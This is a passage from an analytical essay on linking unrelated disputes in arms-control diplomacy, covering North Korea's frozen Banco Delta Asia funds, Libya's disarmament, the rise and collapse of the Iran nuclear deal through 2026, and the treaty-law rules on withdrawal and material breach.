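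American officials called this law enforcement, separate from the talks. Stuart Levey, the Treasury official in charge, said in Radio Free Asia's *U.S. Fears Spread of Deadly Weapons by North Korea, Official Says* (2005) that his job was to stop North Korea from using the financial system for crime. The Treasury had already used the same legal power against banks in Latvia, Belarus, Syria, Burma and northern Cyprus. A government also has obvious reasons to act against people who forge its currency, even while it is negotiating with their country about other matters.

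Some of the bank's business did concern weapons, however. *Banco Delta Asia comes clean over purchase of gold from North Korea*, published by Risk.net, reports that the bank admitted providing services to Tanchon Commercial Bank, which Washington had blacklisted as North Korea's main financial agent for arms sales. Levey also mentioned a presidential order of June 2005 against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The action was therefore more closely related to the subject of the talks than the law-enforcement case implied, although counterfeiting and cigarette smuggling were unrelated to reactors.

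North Korean leaders treated it as proof of American hostility. After a short session in November 2005, they refused to return to the talks until the United States settled the matter. They tested missiles in July 2006 and a nuclear device on 9 October.

The frozen money is a better explanation for North Korea's boycott of the talks than for its nuclear test. North Korea had declared in February 2005, months before the Treasury acted, that it possessed nuclear weapons. The day after the joint statement, it said it would not dismantle them until it received a light-water reactor for generating electricity, a sequence the United States had not agreed to. Without the banking dispute, the talks would have continued longer, but probably not smoothly.

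The events of 2007 are clearer evidence that the money mattered. On 13 February, North Korea agreed to shut down its reactor at Yongbyon and readmit IAEA inspectors within 60 days, in return for a first delivery of 50,000 tonnes of fuel oil. The United States separately promised to resolve the banking issue within 30 days. In March, the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Finalizes Rule Against Banco Delta Asia* announced that the ban on the bank would become final. Ho reported for Voice of America that this could free the frozen assets, because it closed the American investigation and left Macau to decide what to do with them.

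But the ban also deterred the banks needed to move the money. Washington agreed to the return of the full sum, but the Bank of China would not take it, and the April deadline for shutting down the reactor passed. In June the Federal Reserve Bank of New York sent the funds to Russia's central bank, which passed them to a commercial bank where North Korea held an account. North Korea confirmed receipt on 25 June. By mid-July it had shut down the reactor, and inspectors were back at Yongbyon for the first time since North Korea expelled them at the end of 2002.

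North Korea had refused to take a first step until it got $25 million back, and it took that step within weeks of receiving the money. But it kept its plutonium and its weapons, and it could restart the reactor. Returning the money also gave American critics grounds to argue that North Korea had learned to stay away from talks until it was paid to come back. The ban outlasted the talks by more than a decade, and FinCEN (2020) withdrew its finding against the bank only in August 2020. NK News' *US lifts sanctions against Macao bank accused of North Korea money laundering* says the withdrawal followed years of appeals and the settlement of a lawsuit, so it seems to have had more to do with the bank's persistence than with North Korea's behaviour.

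### Japan and the abductions

Japan brought a separate grievance to the same talks. In 2002 Kim Jong-il, North Korea's leader, admitted that his country's agents had kidnapped 13 Japanese citizens in the 1970s and 1980s. Five returned to Japan. North Korea said the other eight were dead, but many Japanese did not believe it. Under the February 2007 agreement, the other five governments were to share the cost of up to a million tonnes of fuel oil or equivalent aid, but Japan refused to pay its part until there was progress on the abductions.

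This was tactical linkage, and no Japanese government could easily have avoided it, because the families of the missing had wide public support. The other governments limited the damage by going ahead with their own deliveries and looking for someone to cover Japan's share. Aid still arrived late, and in 2008 North Korea slowed its work on disabling Yongbyon, citing the delays. It agreed that summer to reopen its investigation of the abductions but postponed it when Japan's prime minister resigned.

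Japan's condition made the talks harder but did not decide their outcome. The talks broke down in December 2008 over how to verify North Korea's declaration of its nuclear activities. The following April, after the Security Council condemned a rocket launch, North Korea expelled the inspectors again. Japan had withheld the aid without recovering any of its missing citizens.

### Libya's two bargains

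Muammar Qaddafi took power in Libya in 1969 and began seeking nuclear weapons soon afterwards. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland and killed 270 people. Britain and the United States charged two Libyan agents, and in 1992 the Security Council imposed sanctions to make Libya surrender them. The United States already had its own, wider sanctions.

For several years the bombing seems to have blocked any deal on weapons. Pauly cites a Libyan official's claim that the government offered to give up its nuclear programme before the UN sanctions began, and received a cool response. The official was an interested party, but the victims' families had become a strong lobby in Washington, and any American official who bargained with Qaddafi over other issues risked appearing to forgive him.

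In August 1998 Britain and the United States separated the two disputes. They offered to suspend the UN sanctions if Libya handed over the suspects for trial in the Netherlands, but American sanctions would stay until it also gave up its weapons programmes. Libya surrendered the men in April 1999, and the Council suspended its sanctions at once. Washington had a practical motive, since African and Arab governments were losing patience with the UN sanctions and the coalition might have broken up.

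In August 2003 Libya accepted responsibility for its officials' actions and agreed to pay each victim's family up to $10 million in instalments. It would pay the first $4 million only if UN sanctions ended permanently, the next $4 million only if American sanctions ended, and the last $2 million only if the United States removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The Council lifted its sanctions in September. The instalments gave the families, who had opposed sanctions relief for years, a financial interest in lifting sanctions.

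On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The Lockerbie settlement had helped by showing Libyan leaders that a specific concession would bring the relief attached to it, and by allowing the American government to stop seeking Qaddafi's overthrow.

The suspension of UN sanctions in 1999 did not make Libya's leaders want to disarm, and the country expanded its nuclear purchases afterward. In late 2001 or early 2002, according to Pauly, Libya paid between $100 million and $200 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges. The seller was A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who ran a smuggling network.

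The Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq with changing Qaddafi's mind. The timing partly supports this, since his son Seif approached British intelligence in early 2003, when American forces were gathering around Iraq. But secret talks began before the invasion and made little progress in the months after it, when the threat should have seemed strongest. They advanced after October, when American and British agents removed centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya and showed Libyan officials the evidence privately. Pauly reports that Seif said this discretion reassured his father, who had feared a pretext for war. When American troops captured Saddam in December, Qaddafi hesitated, and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, telephoned to reassure him.

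Libya probably entered negotiations out of fear, and the promise that it could survive a deal kept it negotiating. Decades of sanctions had also left its oil industry producing half as much as at its peak in the 1970s, so it had much to gain from sanctions relief. The United States lifted most of its sanctions after Libya shipped its nuclear equipment abroad, and restored full diplomatic relations in May 2006.

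### After the intervention of 2011

A month later Britain and Libya signed a letter in which each promised not to threaten or use force against the other. In March 2011, as Qaddafi's forces advanced on rebels in Benghazi, the Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians. Britain, France and the United States began bombing, and NATO took over the campaign. Rebels killed Qaddafi that October.

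Pauly regards this as a broken assurance. Others can reply that the 2003 bargain concerned weapons and terrorism, and that nobody had promised to tolerate whatever Qaddafi did to his own population. The promise of sanctions relief had also held for more than seven years. But rulers who consider giving up weapons care about their own survival as well as trade. Judging by their memoirs, Obama and his advisers gave almost no thought to the 2003 bargain when they decided to intervene. A government can thus undo an assurance unintentionally when the officials handling a new crisis don't think about the old agreement.

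Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had used promises of security to disarm Libya before attacking it. Iran's supreme leader made a similar point that month. In 2018, before a planned summit between Trump and Kim Jong Un, national security adviser John Bolton offered Libya as the model for North Korean disarmament. North Korean officials reacted furiously, and Trump briefly cancelled the meeting. British officials had reportedly wanted Bolton kept out of the 2003 talks with Libya.

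It is harder to show that the 2011 intervention in Libya changed what North Korea did, because North Korea had already tested two nuclear devices and had strong reasons to keep its weapons. The intervention did make American assurances less convincing, since a ruler offered sanctions relief could now answer that Qaddafi had received it and was still killed.

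## The Iran nuclear deal and disputes outside it

Iran's supreme leader had treated Libya as a warning in 2011, but in 2015 his government accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The negotiators deliberately kept the deal narrow by deferring most disputes over Iran's missiles, its support for armed groups abroad and its treatment of its own people. The sanctions tied to those disputes stayed in place.

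### The bargain of 2015

On 14 July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The deal mainly concerned uranium enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%, most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and weapons usually need about 90%. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for either use, so a country with a civilian enrichment plant has much of what it needs to make material for a bomb.

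The deal barred Iran for 15 years from enriching uranium above 3.67% and from keeping more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. For ten years Iran could enrich only at Natanz, with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. It also stopped enriching at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, and disabled a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium. American officials estimated that these steps raised Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year.

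Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants daily and monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA access to more information and places, including sites a government has not declared. If Iran refused a visit to a suspect site, the parties had a procedure for settling the matter within 24 days.

Sanctions relief began on 16 January 2016, once the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first steps. The United Nations and the European Union lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions. The United States stopped penalising foreign companies for buying Iranian oil or dealing with most Iranian banks. It kept its sanctions over terrorism, missiles and human rights, and it still barred Americans from most trade with Iran. The next day the US Treasury sanctioned 11 people and companies linked to Iran's missile programme. The JCPOA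 allowed this, but many Iranians saw it as bad faith.

Missiles were hard to separate from the nuclear issue because a long-range missile is an obvious way to deliver a nuclear warhead. Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the JCPOA, "called upon" Iran not to work on missiles designed to be capable of carrying nuclear weapons. Iran replied that it had designed none of its missiles for that purpose and that the wording was not a ban. The negotiators had left most of the missile issue unresolved.

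### Banks and the remaining sanctions

A European bank could now lawfully finance a factory in Iran, but it had to keep American staff out of the transaction and could not pass payments through New York, where banks settle most dollar transfers. It also had to check that its customer was not a front for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces with large business interests, because the United States still threatened foreign banks that dealt with the Guards. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas had agreed to pay almost $9 billion, more than any bank expected to earn in Iran, for breaking American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

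In May 2016 Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London and encouraged them to do legitimate business with Iran. Stuart Levey, who had run the Treasury's campaign against Banco Delta Asia, was by then chief legal officer of HSBC. He replied in the Wall Street Journal that HSBC had no intention of doing new business in Iran, and pointed out that Washington was urging foreign banks to do business it still barred American banks from doing.

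That April, Iran's central bank governor, Valiollah Seif, complained that his country had gained "almost nothing" from the JCPOA. This was an exaggeration, since oil exports roughly doubled and the IMF estimated growth of more than 12% in the first year of sanctions relief. But Iranians had expected foreign investment and normal banking, which came slowly. Iran was partly to blame, because its banks were opaque and it had not met international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing.

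The parties had partly foreseen this problem. In the JCPOA the United States and the European Union promised to avoid policies specifically intended to harm normal trade with Iran. The promise did not require any bank to lend, and its limits were easy to test. In July 2017 the White House said that Trump had urged other leaders at a summit in Hamburg to stop doing business with states that sponsor terrorism, especially Iran. Iran could call this an attack on the relief it had been promised, even if Washington could defend it as counterterrorism policy.

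### Why the United States left

American law required the president to certify to Congress that continued sanctions relief was justified, and in October 2017 Trump declined to do so. In January 2018 he said he would leave the deal unless European governments helped to fix it. He wanted immediate access for inspectors to any site they asked for, permanent limits to keep Iran far from a bomb, and restrictions on its missiles.

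American and European diplomats spent the spring negotiating a supplementary agreement. By most accounts they came close to agreeing on missiles and inspections but could not agree on what to do when the enrichment limits expired. The hardest question in the talks was therefore a nuclear one, which counts against the view that the nuclear objections were a pretext. It is uncertain whether Trump would have stayed in the deal if the Europeans had given way.

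President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal (the JCPOA) on 8 May 2018. His nuclear reasons were that the limits would expire, that inspectors lacked an unqualified right to enter military sites, and that documents Israel had taken from a Tehran archive showed Iran had lied about its past weapons work. He also said that the deal did not address Iran's missiles or its support for terrorism, and that sanctions relief had helped pay for both. He did not establish that Iran was breaking the limits. The IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within them, apart from two small excesses of heavy water in 2016, which Iran corrected.

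Two weeks later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo set out twelve demands for a new agreement. Three were about the nuclear programme and one was about missiles. The other eight covered American prisoners and Iran's conduct in the region, including its forces in Syria and its aid to Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthis in Yemen. Iran would now have to change most of its foreign policy to recover its sanctions relief.

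### Iran's breaches from 2019

Iran stayed within the main limits for another year while European governments looked for ways to preserve trade. They set up a company to handle payments without dollars, but it did not complete its first transaction, for medical goods, until March 2020. Large European firms had already left Iran to protect their American business. In May 2019 the United States ended the last waivers for buyers of Iranian oil, and Iran announced it would start reducing its compliance.

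The JCPOA recorded Iran's position that renewed sanctions would be grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Iran did not claim to be leaving the deal, and said its steps to reduce its commitments were reversible.

| Date | What Iran did | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the 300 kg limit and enriched to about 4.5% | The United States ended the oil waivers |
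| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow | A French plan for a $15 billion credit line stalled |
| January 2020 | Dropped its last limits on centrifuge numbers | An American drone killed General Qassem Soleimani |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20% | Gunmen killed the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, an attack Iran blamed on Israel |
| February 2021 | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol | A deadline for sanctions relief set by Iran's parliament passed |
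| April 2021 | Enriched to 60% | An explosion damaged the Natanz plant, and Iran blamed Israel |

The order of events does not prove that each incident caused the next step. Iran had planned a further reduction in its compliance for January 2020 before Soleimani died. But the first breaches were small and came about 60 days apart, which suggests that Iran was seeking economic relief. The later ones were larger and followed violence as well as sanctions. Iran cited medical and other civilian uses for uranium enriched to 60%, but few foreign governments believed it needed any.

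Enriching uranium to 60% takes nearly all the work required to reach 90%. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran's breakout time had fallen from about 12 months in 2018 to about 12 days. Building a usable weapon would have taken longer. Later inspections could not fully make up for the loss of monitoring. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) notes that inspectors have had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021 and cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has.

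### The revival talks of 2022

President Biden took office wanting to restore the JCPOA. Talks began in Vienna in April 2021, with European diplomats carrying messages because Iran refused to meet American negotiators directly. By early March 2022 the text was almost finished, but two demands largely unrelated to enrichment then delayed the agreement.

Russia made the first demand on 5 March 2022, nine days after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov asked for written guarantees that the new Western sanctions would not affect Russia's trade, investment or military cooperation with Iran. This was tactical linkage. Russia had some leverage because it had shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium out of Iran in 2015 and would probably have taken the surplus again. It may also have welcomed delay, since Iranian oil would have competed with its own. The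 talks on reviving the deal paused on 11 March.

Four days later Lavrov said he had the guarantees. American officials said they had promised only not to sanction Russian work on nuclear projects covered by the JCPOA. Russia had either wanted only that from the start or decided to settle for it. The two governments resolved the dispute in ten days by exempting the activities the agreement required and keeping the rest of the Ukraine sanctions in place. Iran also did not want its sanctions relief to depend on a Russian war.

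The second demand came from Iran, which wanted the Revolutionary Guards removed from the American list of foreign terrorist organisations. Trump's administration had added them in April 2019. Iran argued that the listing was part of the pressure that followed the American exit from the deal, so an American return should reverse it. This was plausible, because the Treasury had also relabelled some economic sanctions in those years as counterterrorism measures, including sanctions on Iran's central bank. Biden's negotiators were ready to lift many of these sanctions, but they considered the Guards' listing a separate matter and wanted a separate concession for removing it, such as a promise not to attack American officials in revenge for Soleimani's killing.

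Removing the listing would have brought Iran little money, because other American sanctions on the Guards would have remained. It still mattered politically in both countries. In May 2022 the Senate voted 62 to 33 for a non-binding motion against delisting, and Biden had by then decided to keep the Guards on the list. Iran dropped the demand in August, according to American officials.

The parties still had no agreement, and the remaining obstacles were mostly nuclear or concerned the JCPOA itself. IAEA inspectors had found traces of processed uranium at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. Iran wanted the IAEA to close that investigation before the revived agreement took full effect. The American and European governments answered that the investigation arose from Iran's separate obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and they could not bargain it away. Iran also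 wanted an assurance that the United States would not leave the deal again under its next president, but Biden could not give one.

The dispute over the Guards may still have done harm by using up the spring and summer. In September Iranian police detained a young woman, Mahsa Amini, who died in custody, and the government violently suppressed the protests that followed. Russia was also starting to use Iranian drones in Ukraine. Neither development concerned Iran's nuclear program, but both made a deal that would send money to Iran much harder to defend. In November a bystander filmed Biden saying that the JCPOA was dead. Spillover from these disputes helped end the talks, which had already stalled over the uranium traces and the guarantees.

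### Snapback

The JCPOA had a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring the United Nations sanctions without a new vote that a veto could block. It worked as follows:

1. A party that believed another was failing to keep its commitments took the complaint to a joint commission, and then if necessary to ministers or an advisory board. This could take about 35 days.
2. If the party was still dissatisfied, it could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
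3. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If no member proposed one, the Council's president had to.
4. If the Council adopted no such resolution, the old sanctions returned automatically.

Any permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing a resolution to keep them lifted. Russia and China accepted this in 2015, giving up their usual power to protect Iran. The procedure was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

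The United States tried to use the snapback mechanism to restore UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal. It argued that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members disagreed, and most governments ignored its claim that the sanctions had returned.

Britain, France and Germany, which were still parties to the deal, notified the Council on 28 August 2025. They cited Iran's stockpile and other nuclear breaches, not its drones or human rights record. They offered to delay for up to six months if Iran restored inspections, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran did not satisfy the three countries. A resolution to continue sanctions relief won only four votes on 19 September, as did a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay a week later. Six earlier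 resolutions have applied again since 28 September, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

Russia, China and Iran rejected the result. They said the Europeans had skipped steps in the complaints procedure and themselves broken the JCPOA by keeping sanctions they should have lifted in 2023. The Europeans replied that they had started the procedure in January 2020 and tried for years to resolve the dispute. In a joint statement with the United States, published as the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they called the restored resolutions a legal and operational reality.

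Snapback worked as its designers intended, but it could be used only once. Russia or China would veto any further United Nations sanctions. Lifting the restored sanctions would require a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Iran is therefore again in the position Iraq faced under paragraph 22.

### The strikes and the loss of inspections

The dispute had become a war by the time the Europeans acted. American and Iranian negotiators had been meeting since April 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its NPT safeguards agreement, which lets the agency check nuclear material. The finding concerned the old traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

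The IAEA estimated that just before the attacks Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, nearly 50 times the JCPOA limit. This included 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the 440.9 kg would be enough for ten weapons, by an IAEA yardstick, if Iran enriched it further.

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. On 9 September the agency and Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran had warned that snapback would end the agreement, and soon afterwards declared it void. According to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites by November, but not to the bombed ones. Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, when the board passed another resolution demanding information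 about the stockpile.

Iran was now linking its inspection duties to both sanctions and its security. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The agency replied, and still maintains, that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The legal argument is strong, but Iran's fear is also understandable, because an accurate report on where the uranium is would also show its enemies what to bomb. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that military action had followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. Iran accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' authority as cover for the attacks.

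This does not justify everything Iran has withheld. Iran has not told the IAEA the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it declared before the war. The American and European governments say there is no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out of the damaged sites. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the agency's board in September 2026 that safe access was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). But the IAEA had said it was willing to examine design information about the Isfahan plant in Tehran, so nobody would have had to enter a damaged building.

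### War, sanctions and inspections in 2026

Grossi, the IAEA's director general, joined American and Iranian negotiators in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. Two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Most of the fighting was over by April, but the war added two disputes to the nuclear one, one over the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and the other over an American naval blockade.

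On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that dealt with all of these at once. Under a final agreement, Iran would at a minimum dilute its highly enriched uranium. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Washington suspended its oil sanctions until 21 August. TVC News' *US, Iran Launch 60-Day Talks as Washington Eases Oil Sanctions* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed the suspension to Iranian commitments on free passage through the strait and access for inspectors. Iran could therefore lose this relief after a clash at sea, even if it let the inspectors in.

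The two governments soon disagreed about the terms of their agreement. American officials said Iran had accepted the return of inspectors, and Iranian officials denied making any new nuclear commitment. They also differed over how Iran would use $12 billion in frozen funds. Gulf News' *Trump signals fresh US-Iran thaw, says ‘fair deal’ within reach* reports that Washington wanted Iran to spend the money on American farm products, while Iran's central bank expected to buy a wider range of goods.

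Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. On 19 July an Iranian deputy foreign minister said that the United States had stopped carrying out its commitments and that Iran was responding in kind, according to a Persian text of the IAEA's November report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published. Abdalla (2026) reported in *Stalemate on the strait as deadline for US-Iran agreement expires* that the deadline for a final agreement passed in August with the two sides at an impasse.

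On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, so the Council is unlikely to act. According to the November report, inspectors still visit the Bushehr power reactor, but Iran has not let them into any other declared facility since the February attacks. They cannot locate the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. The IAEA says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of this uranium to weapons, but it does not claim that Iran has done so. Grossi has proposed revisiting the Cairo arrangements and resuming inspections in small steps.

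Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider agreement. By the end of November, Iran's parliament speaker was refusing any talks until the United States met seven conditions. According to ETV Bharat, these include an end to the blockade, sanctions relief, the release of frozen funds and a formal declaration that the war is over. An American official had told The Jerusalem Post in September that there would be no deal without progress on nuclear issues (*Donald Trump willing to bend on Iran sanctions*). Each government was refusing to resolve the other's most urgent problem until its own was addressed.

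In early December, Trump said that the United States was no longer looking for any agreement. India TV's *Trump rules out deal with Iran* reports that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman repeated that the war and the blockade had to end before any nuclear discussion. Al-Sharif writes in *Trump’s ‘no war, no peace’ strategy on Iran has run its course* that Iranian legislators have put forward a bill to leave the NPT. Withdrawal would remove the legal basis for the few inspections that continue.

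### Whether the deal was too narrow

In April 2015, before the JCPOA was finished, former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and George Shultz argued against a narrow deal in the Wall Street Journal. They wrote that without a link between nuclear and political restraint, America's allies would think the United States had accepted Iranian dominance of the region in return for temporary nuclear cooperation. Israel and Saudi Arabia largely saw it that way. Most Republicans in Congress opposed the JCPOA from the start, and Iran's missile tests and support for armed groups gave them new arguments each year. On this reading, an agreement that left the United States and Iran enemies could last only until its opponents won an election.

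The Obama administration thought a wider negotiation would probably have produced nothing. Iran regarded its missiles and allies as its main defence against stronger enemies. Russia and China had supported sanctions over the nuclear programme but had little interest in sanctions over Hezbollah. American officials also argued, much as Warnke had about SALT, that every other quarrel with Iran would be more dangerous if Iran had a bomb. Iran's record supports this reading, since it kept to the deal's main limits for more than three years, including the first year after the United States left.

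The wider approach has worked poorly as a bargaining strategy. In the years after Pompeo's twelve demands, Iran raised its uranium enrichment level from 3.67% to 60% and kept arming its allies. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged its enrichment plants, which the JCPOA never attempted. But under the JCPOA, Iran had no 60% uranium, and inspectors knew where its enriched uranium was.

The JCPOA seems to have ended when it did more because of outside disputes than because of any breach of its limits. Those disputes weakened the sanctions relief Iran received and strengthened American opposition to the deal. Even without them, the deal might not have lasted. The limit on centrifuges would have loosened by 2026, and the caps on enrichment and stockpiles were due to end in 2031. The parties would have needed a second agreement by then, and the European talks of 2018 suggest that it would have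 been hard to reach even if the parties had discussed only uranium.

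## What treaties and law allow a state to link

If Iran leaves the NPT, as some of its legislators want, it will have to give three months' notice and a reason connected with the treaty's subject. Most arms control treaties have a similar rule. These rules seem to exclude leaving over trade, human rights or a distant war, but a government can usually get around them. International law is stricter with a state that stops complying with a treaty without leaving it, though there is rarely a court to enforce the law. Several American laws have required presidents to link issues.

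### Exit clauses

New START let a party withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events related to the subject matter of this Treaty" had jeopardised its supreme interests, as Johnson notes in *Sealing Pandora's Box* (2025). The NPT and the 1991 START treaty, which New START replaced, have nearly the same wording.

| Treaty | Notice period | Reason the departing state must give |
|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968) | Three months, to all parties and the UN Security Council | Extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject |
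| START (1991) | Six months | The same |
| Open Skies (1992) | Six months | None |
| New START (2010) | Three months | The same as the NPT and START |

New START's three-month withdrawal period is short. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a study of 86 international agreements in which even a four-month period ranked only at the 28th percentile. A government angry about a war could leave the treaty before the two sides had time to negotiate.

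The words "if it decides" leave the judgement to the departing state. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) stresses that withdrawal needs nobody's consent. Other parties can object that the stated events are unrelated to the treaty, but they usually have no tribunal to hear the complaint. Under the NPT they can turn to the Security Council, which cannot veto a withdrawal but can impose sanctions if it considers the withdrawal a threat to peace.

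In March 1993, North Korea gave notice under the clause that it would leave the NPT, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the IAEA's demand to inspect two suspect sites. The United States, Britain and Russia, which hold the treaty's official documents, publicly questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. North Korea halted its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003, it revived the old notice and claimed that only one more day had to pass before the withdrawal took effect. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise this withdrawal as legitimate, but inspectors did not return as a result.

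The subject-matter rule probably affects how governments explain an exit more than whether they leave. A competent lawyer can connect most security disputes to weapons. If Russia had wanted to withdraw from New START in 2023, it could have cited the attacks on its strategic bases that it blamed on Washington. A notice that mentioned only economic sanctions would have been harder to justify.

A serious violation doesn't oblige the other side to leave a treaty. Rose Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, who helped negotiate New START, did not think that Russia's suspension jeopardised supreme American interests. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) found this curious, since the Obama administration had urged the Senate in 2010 to approve the treaty quickly, arguing that a lack of inspections was dangerous. But the two positions are compatible, because losing inspections was harmful and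 withdrawal would have given up the treaty's limits as well.

Withdrawing from a treaty has some legal advantages over breaking it. Withdrawal ends a state's future obligations, though Helfer points out that it does not excuse earlier violations. It also gives the other parties warning. Russia instead suspended New START, which it could do immediately and reverse when it liked. Arms Control Today notes that under the Russian suspension law, only the president could decide whether to return to the treaty.

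### Material breach and changed circumstances

New START had no suspension clause, so Russia had to rely on general treaty law. The main rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, to which Russia is a party. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

Article 60 covers material breach, which means repudiating a treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. If one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, the other may terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it. The breach has to be of that treaty, so a partner's violation of a trade agreement doesn't entitle a state to stop missile inspections under Article 60.

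Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. A state can invoke it only if two conditions hold:

- The original circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent to the treaty.
- The change radically transforms the obligations that they still have to perform.

Under Article 62, a state also cannot rely on a change that results from its own breach of an international obligation owed to another party to the treaty. Courts have read the article narrowly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to leave a dam project agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977. Communism had since collapsed in both countries, but the court held that political conditions were not closely enough connected to the treaty's purpose. If worse relations were enough, states could use Article 62 to leave arms control treaties when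 they were most likely to want to.

### Russia's legal case

Russia invoked both grounds. In February 2023 its Foreign Ministry concluded that the United States was in material breach of New START. Its strongest argument was its old complaint that Washington had wrongly stopped counting more than 100 launchers and bombers. The numerical limits were the core of the treaty, so exceeding them by that many could well have been a material breach.

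The United States denied any breach. The State Department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023) notes that the two sides had already agreed on extra voluntary measures to address Russian concerns about the submarine launchers. Russia's refusal to meet in the treaty's commission makes its claim look weak, but no court ruled on it.

The ministry also combined this complaint with others that Article 60 doesn't cover, including NATO's nuclear policy and general Western hostility. These fitted better with its claim of changed circumstances. It cited New START's preamble, printed in *Further Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2010), in which the parties described working towards a relationship based on "mutual trust, openness, predictability, and cooperation". Russia argued that it would not have signed without such principles,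 and that an American policy of seeking its "strategic defeat" contradicted them.

According to Parsie, Gottemoeller and Brown replied that American help for Ukraine did not change the treaty's basis or the extent of its obligations. They have the better argument on obligations, since Russia had to accept the same 18 inspections a year in 2023 as in 2011. Russia could argue that admitting Americans to bases it was using in a war had become a heavier burden, but the U.S. State Department noted that the treaty already let each host protect the sites under inspection.

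Two other facts weaken Russia's case. It agreed to extend the treaty in February 2021, seven years after it seized Crimea, when trust was already low. And the change it complained of followed from its own invasion of Ukraine, which the UN General Assembly condemned in March 2022 as a violation of the UN Charter. Russia denies that the invasion was unlawful, but if the Assembly was right, Russia probably could not invoke Article 62.

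Russia's terms for returning also fit poorly with a claim of material breach. A state that suspends a treaty over miscounted launchers should be willing to resume once the count is corrected. But Russia had tied its return to American policy on Ukraine, a condition Ryabkov repeated in comments quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

*Treaties in Limbo*, a 2026 student post from the Fordham International Law Journal, argues that the Vienna Convention provides little guidance on how long a suspension may last or whether an outside political dispute can justify one. The first point is fair, but the second seems overstated, since Articles 60 and 62 leave very little room for outside disputes. Russia's suspension of New START lasted until the treaty expired because nobody could enforce those articles. Expiry left little to dispute, and in February 2026 Russia took the view that neither side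 had any remaining obligations under the treaty, according to TASS.

### Countermeasures

The law allows one kind of linkage between unrelated subjects: the countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take in response to another state's prior breach. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often cite them.

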